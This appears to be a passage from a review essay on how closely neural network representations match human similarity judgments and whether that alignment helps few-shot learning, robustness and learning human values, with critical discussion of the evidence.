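Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted a U-shaped relationship between a network's alignment with humans and how well it learns from a few examples. Networks with high or low alignment would learn well and those in the middle would learn worst, so more alignment would not always be better.

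Their argument treats teaching as communication. A teacher describes a new object only by comparisons, such as "it is more like a wolf than a cat", and the student uses these to place the object in its own representation. Let ε be the probability that teacher and student disagree about a comparison. The useful information in each one is then

C = 1 + ε · log₂ ε + (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε)

and the number of comparisons that the student needs is proportional to 1/C.

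| Disagreement | Useful information per comparison, bits | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

When 50% of comparisons are wrong in the student's own terms, a comparison gives the student no information. When 90% are wrong, the student can reverse every comparison and be right nine times out of ten. In this model, low alignment means the student's view reliably reverses the teacher's, which is as informative as a reliable match.

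Sucholutsky and Griffiths then compared 491 networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The next table gives average accuracy for three groups of five networks, chosen by how closely their similarities correlate with the human judgments.

| Test | Most aligned | Closest to average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
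| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

They found the same order when networks learned the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 from a few examples each. To test the curve across all the networks, they squared each network's distance from average alignment and correlated the result with performance, correcting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The correlations with the three tests in the table were between 0.15 and 0.24, so this measure explained 2–6% of the variance, compared with about 20% for learning CIFAR-100 from one example per class. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to measure alignment.

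The data test the theory less closely than the matching curves suggest. The theory puts the worst point where a network agrees with people at chance level, but the middle of the data is the average network, which may well agree with people more often than chance. If even the least aligned networks agree more often than chance, the theory predicts steady improvement across the group rather than a U.

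Differences between network families could also explain the left side of the curve. All the BEiT networks had very low alignment but learned well from few examples, while most MobileNets, which are small, had low to medium alignment and learned poorly. The squared distance can also correlate with performance even if only the most aligned networks perform unusually well. Much of the evidence for a real upturn at low alignment therefore comes from groups of five networks, and the accuracies in the table are not corrected for general ability.

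Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that when high alignment isn't achievable, it may be better to avoid alignment altogether. The AligNet experiment is some evidence against this advice. The UnaligNet versions of three ordinary classifiers moved from 35–39% agreement on THINGS to 47–50%, well below the AligNet versions, yet UnaligNet training still brought most of the gain in learning from one example. The benefit of a strong teacher might have outweighed a penalty for moderate alignment, but there is no sign that partial alignment cancels the benefits of better training. A proper test of the U-shape would require tuning one network to many levels of alignment with the same images and number of steps.

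Alignment also varies by subject. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from networks, while those related to sports or royalty were not. An average alignment score may therefore not apply to the concept a designer cares about.

### Later tests and vision-language models

In 2026, Born and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the AligNet paper, tested how well AligNet-tuned networks agreed with a separate collection of human judgments. The tuning helped most for a network trained on category labels. But fitting another linear transformation to the new judgments improved every network further, even before the researchers added context. The organization learned through AligNet therefore carried over only partly, even though the new images also came from ImageNet. The study did not test whether the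 networks resisted shortcuts.

Vision-language models might learn human categories from text without special tuning. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the Levels triplets to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which matched people on 61.3% of the triplets from distant categories, more than any original student but less than any AligNet student. Newer vision-language models may have closed the gap with the AligNet students.

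*Beginning With You* (Hu, Wang and Zhao, 2025) trained the image encoder of a CLIP model on the human judgments in NIGHTS before training it as usual on 15 million images with text. It reports better results without task-specific tuning across 29 classification and two retrieval benchmarks, with gains on ImageNet appearing after about 15 passes through the data. The first stage made 32 passes through roughly 20,000 triplets. That much early training could help by giving the encoder useful visual features, whether or not they reflect human judgments. A comparison with an encoder first trained on the same images but with non-human choices would show how much the human judgments add.

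Another approach is to compare how people and networks learn, rather than what they know at the end. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues compared 77 pretrained networks with the course of human learning in two tasks. They found that models trained on both images and text learned in a particularly human-like way. Comparing learning comes closer to measuring intended generalization than a similarity score does, because each new image tests the rule the learner has formed so far. But the networks differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on text.

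### From similar images to human values

Concept alignment matters to AI safety researchers mainly because it might help a system learn what people value. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this with written descriptions of actions. In their example, a robot that gets a penalty for stealing candy should conclude that it must avoid other actions its owner would consider harmful, without having to try them.

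The researchers asked people to rate actions and judge how similar the actions were. They also collected similarity judgments from language models. They then gave a simple learning program one model's similarity judgments, which stayed fixed throughout. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of 10 actions from a set of 50 and received a reward based on the human rating of that action. It used the similarity judgments to guess the ratings of actions it had not yet tried.

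A small case shows how the guess depends on similarity. Suppose the program knows the ratings y₁ and y₂ of two actions, whose similarity to each other is s, and that a new action has a similarity t to both. If every action has a similarity of 1 to itself, the estimate for the new action is

ŷ = t · (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s)

Suppose stealing candy is rated −2 and keeping a lost wallet −1, with s = 0.5. If people judge taking a neighbor's bicycle to be fairly similar to both, with t = 0.6, the estimate is −1.2. A program with t = 0.1 would estimate −0.2, rating the theft as almost harmless. An equally large error in s has less effect. With s = 0 and t = 0.6, the estimate is −1.8, which is off by 0.6 instead of 1.0. It therefore matters most that the learner correctly judges how similar new actions are to familiar ones.

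Here the program cannot learn to reverse its similarities, so the predicted error only grows as alignment falls, with no U-shape. The experiments matched this prediction. Programs with more human-like similarities learned the ratings faster, chose fewer harmful actions while learning and did better on new actions. Wynn and colleagues found this for morality and then for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

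This study is only loosely related to perception, since it used no images. The programs also received the similarities between actions instead of having to work them out from raw input. People may have judged two actions similar because both seemed wrong, in which case the similarities already contained some of the values the programs had to learn. Asking people to compare the actions on non-moral grounds, such as where they take place, would show how much of the benefit remains.

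The results support the claim that a learner that groups actions as people do needs less correction, but they do not show that a vision model with human-like sensitivity to spatial frequency would learn values more safely. A household robot would need to connect what it sees to its concepts of actions, for example by recognizing that the object in its gripper is someone else's wallet. A mistake in doing so could lead to harm even if the robot judged the similarity of described actions exactly as people do.

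### Whether matching people imports their limits

Models can now outperform people at recognizing some kinds of images. *LAION-C*, the set of distortions for web-trained models, compared models with people who completed 11,400 trials in a controlled laboratory. The best models matched or beat even the best human observers. Their error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, so some of them made quite different errors from people. Training such a model to reproduce human answers on these images would make it worse at naming what they show.

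How far this objection applies depends on which human answers the training uses. AligNet and NIGHTS use human comparisons of recognizable images, not guesses about images that people could barely make out. A network can learn from these comparisons to group lizards with other animals and still recognize a lizard in an image too noisy for a person to identify. AligNet's results on damaged photographs are consistent with this, since accuracy rose slightly on average, although it fell slightly for the SigLIP models.

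Accuracy also does not guarantee intended behavior. The network that identified hospitals from their X-rays could be accurate without doing what its designers wanted. Similarly, a high score on distorted pictures does not show which features the model used. A designer who wants a model to classify pictures by the animal in them needs pictures whose other cues suggest a different answer, even if the model already outperforms people overall.

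Whether human judgment should be the standard depends on the category. Human usage determines what counts as a dog for the shelter, so if a network and people persistently disagree on clear pictures, the network is wrong for this purpose. But whether a patient has pneumonia does not depend on how similar two X-rays look to anyone. Sucholutsky and Griffiths similarly think that models for protein folding and drug design should match the laws that govern the system instead of human intuition.

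Tests based on human categories must still specify whose judgments to use. Sundaram and colleagues warn that a narrow group of annotators could pass on its biases. NIGHTS includes only unanimous choices, which reduces noise but also removes the cases on which people differ.

The worse performance on pet breeds is an example of networks taking on a limit of human perception. Two breeds can look alike to most people, and training the networks on what looks alike to people made them worse at telling breeds apart. If the shelter needs to identify breeds as well as species, it should get its similarity judgments for breeds from people who know dogs, or leave that part of the network's representation unchanged.
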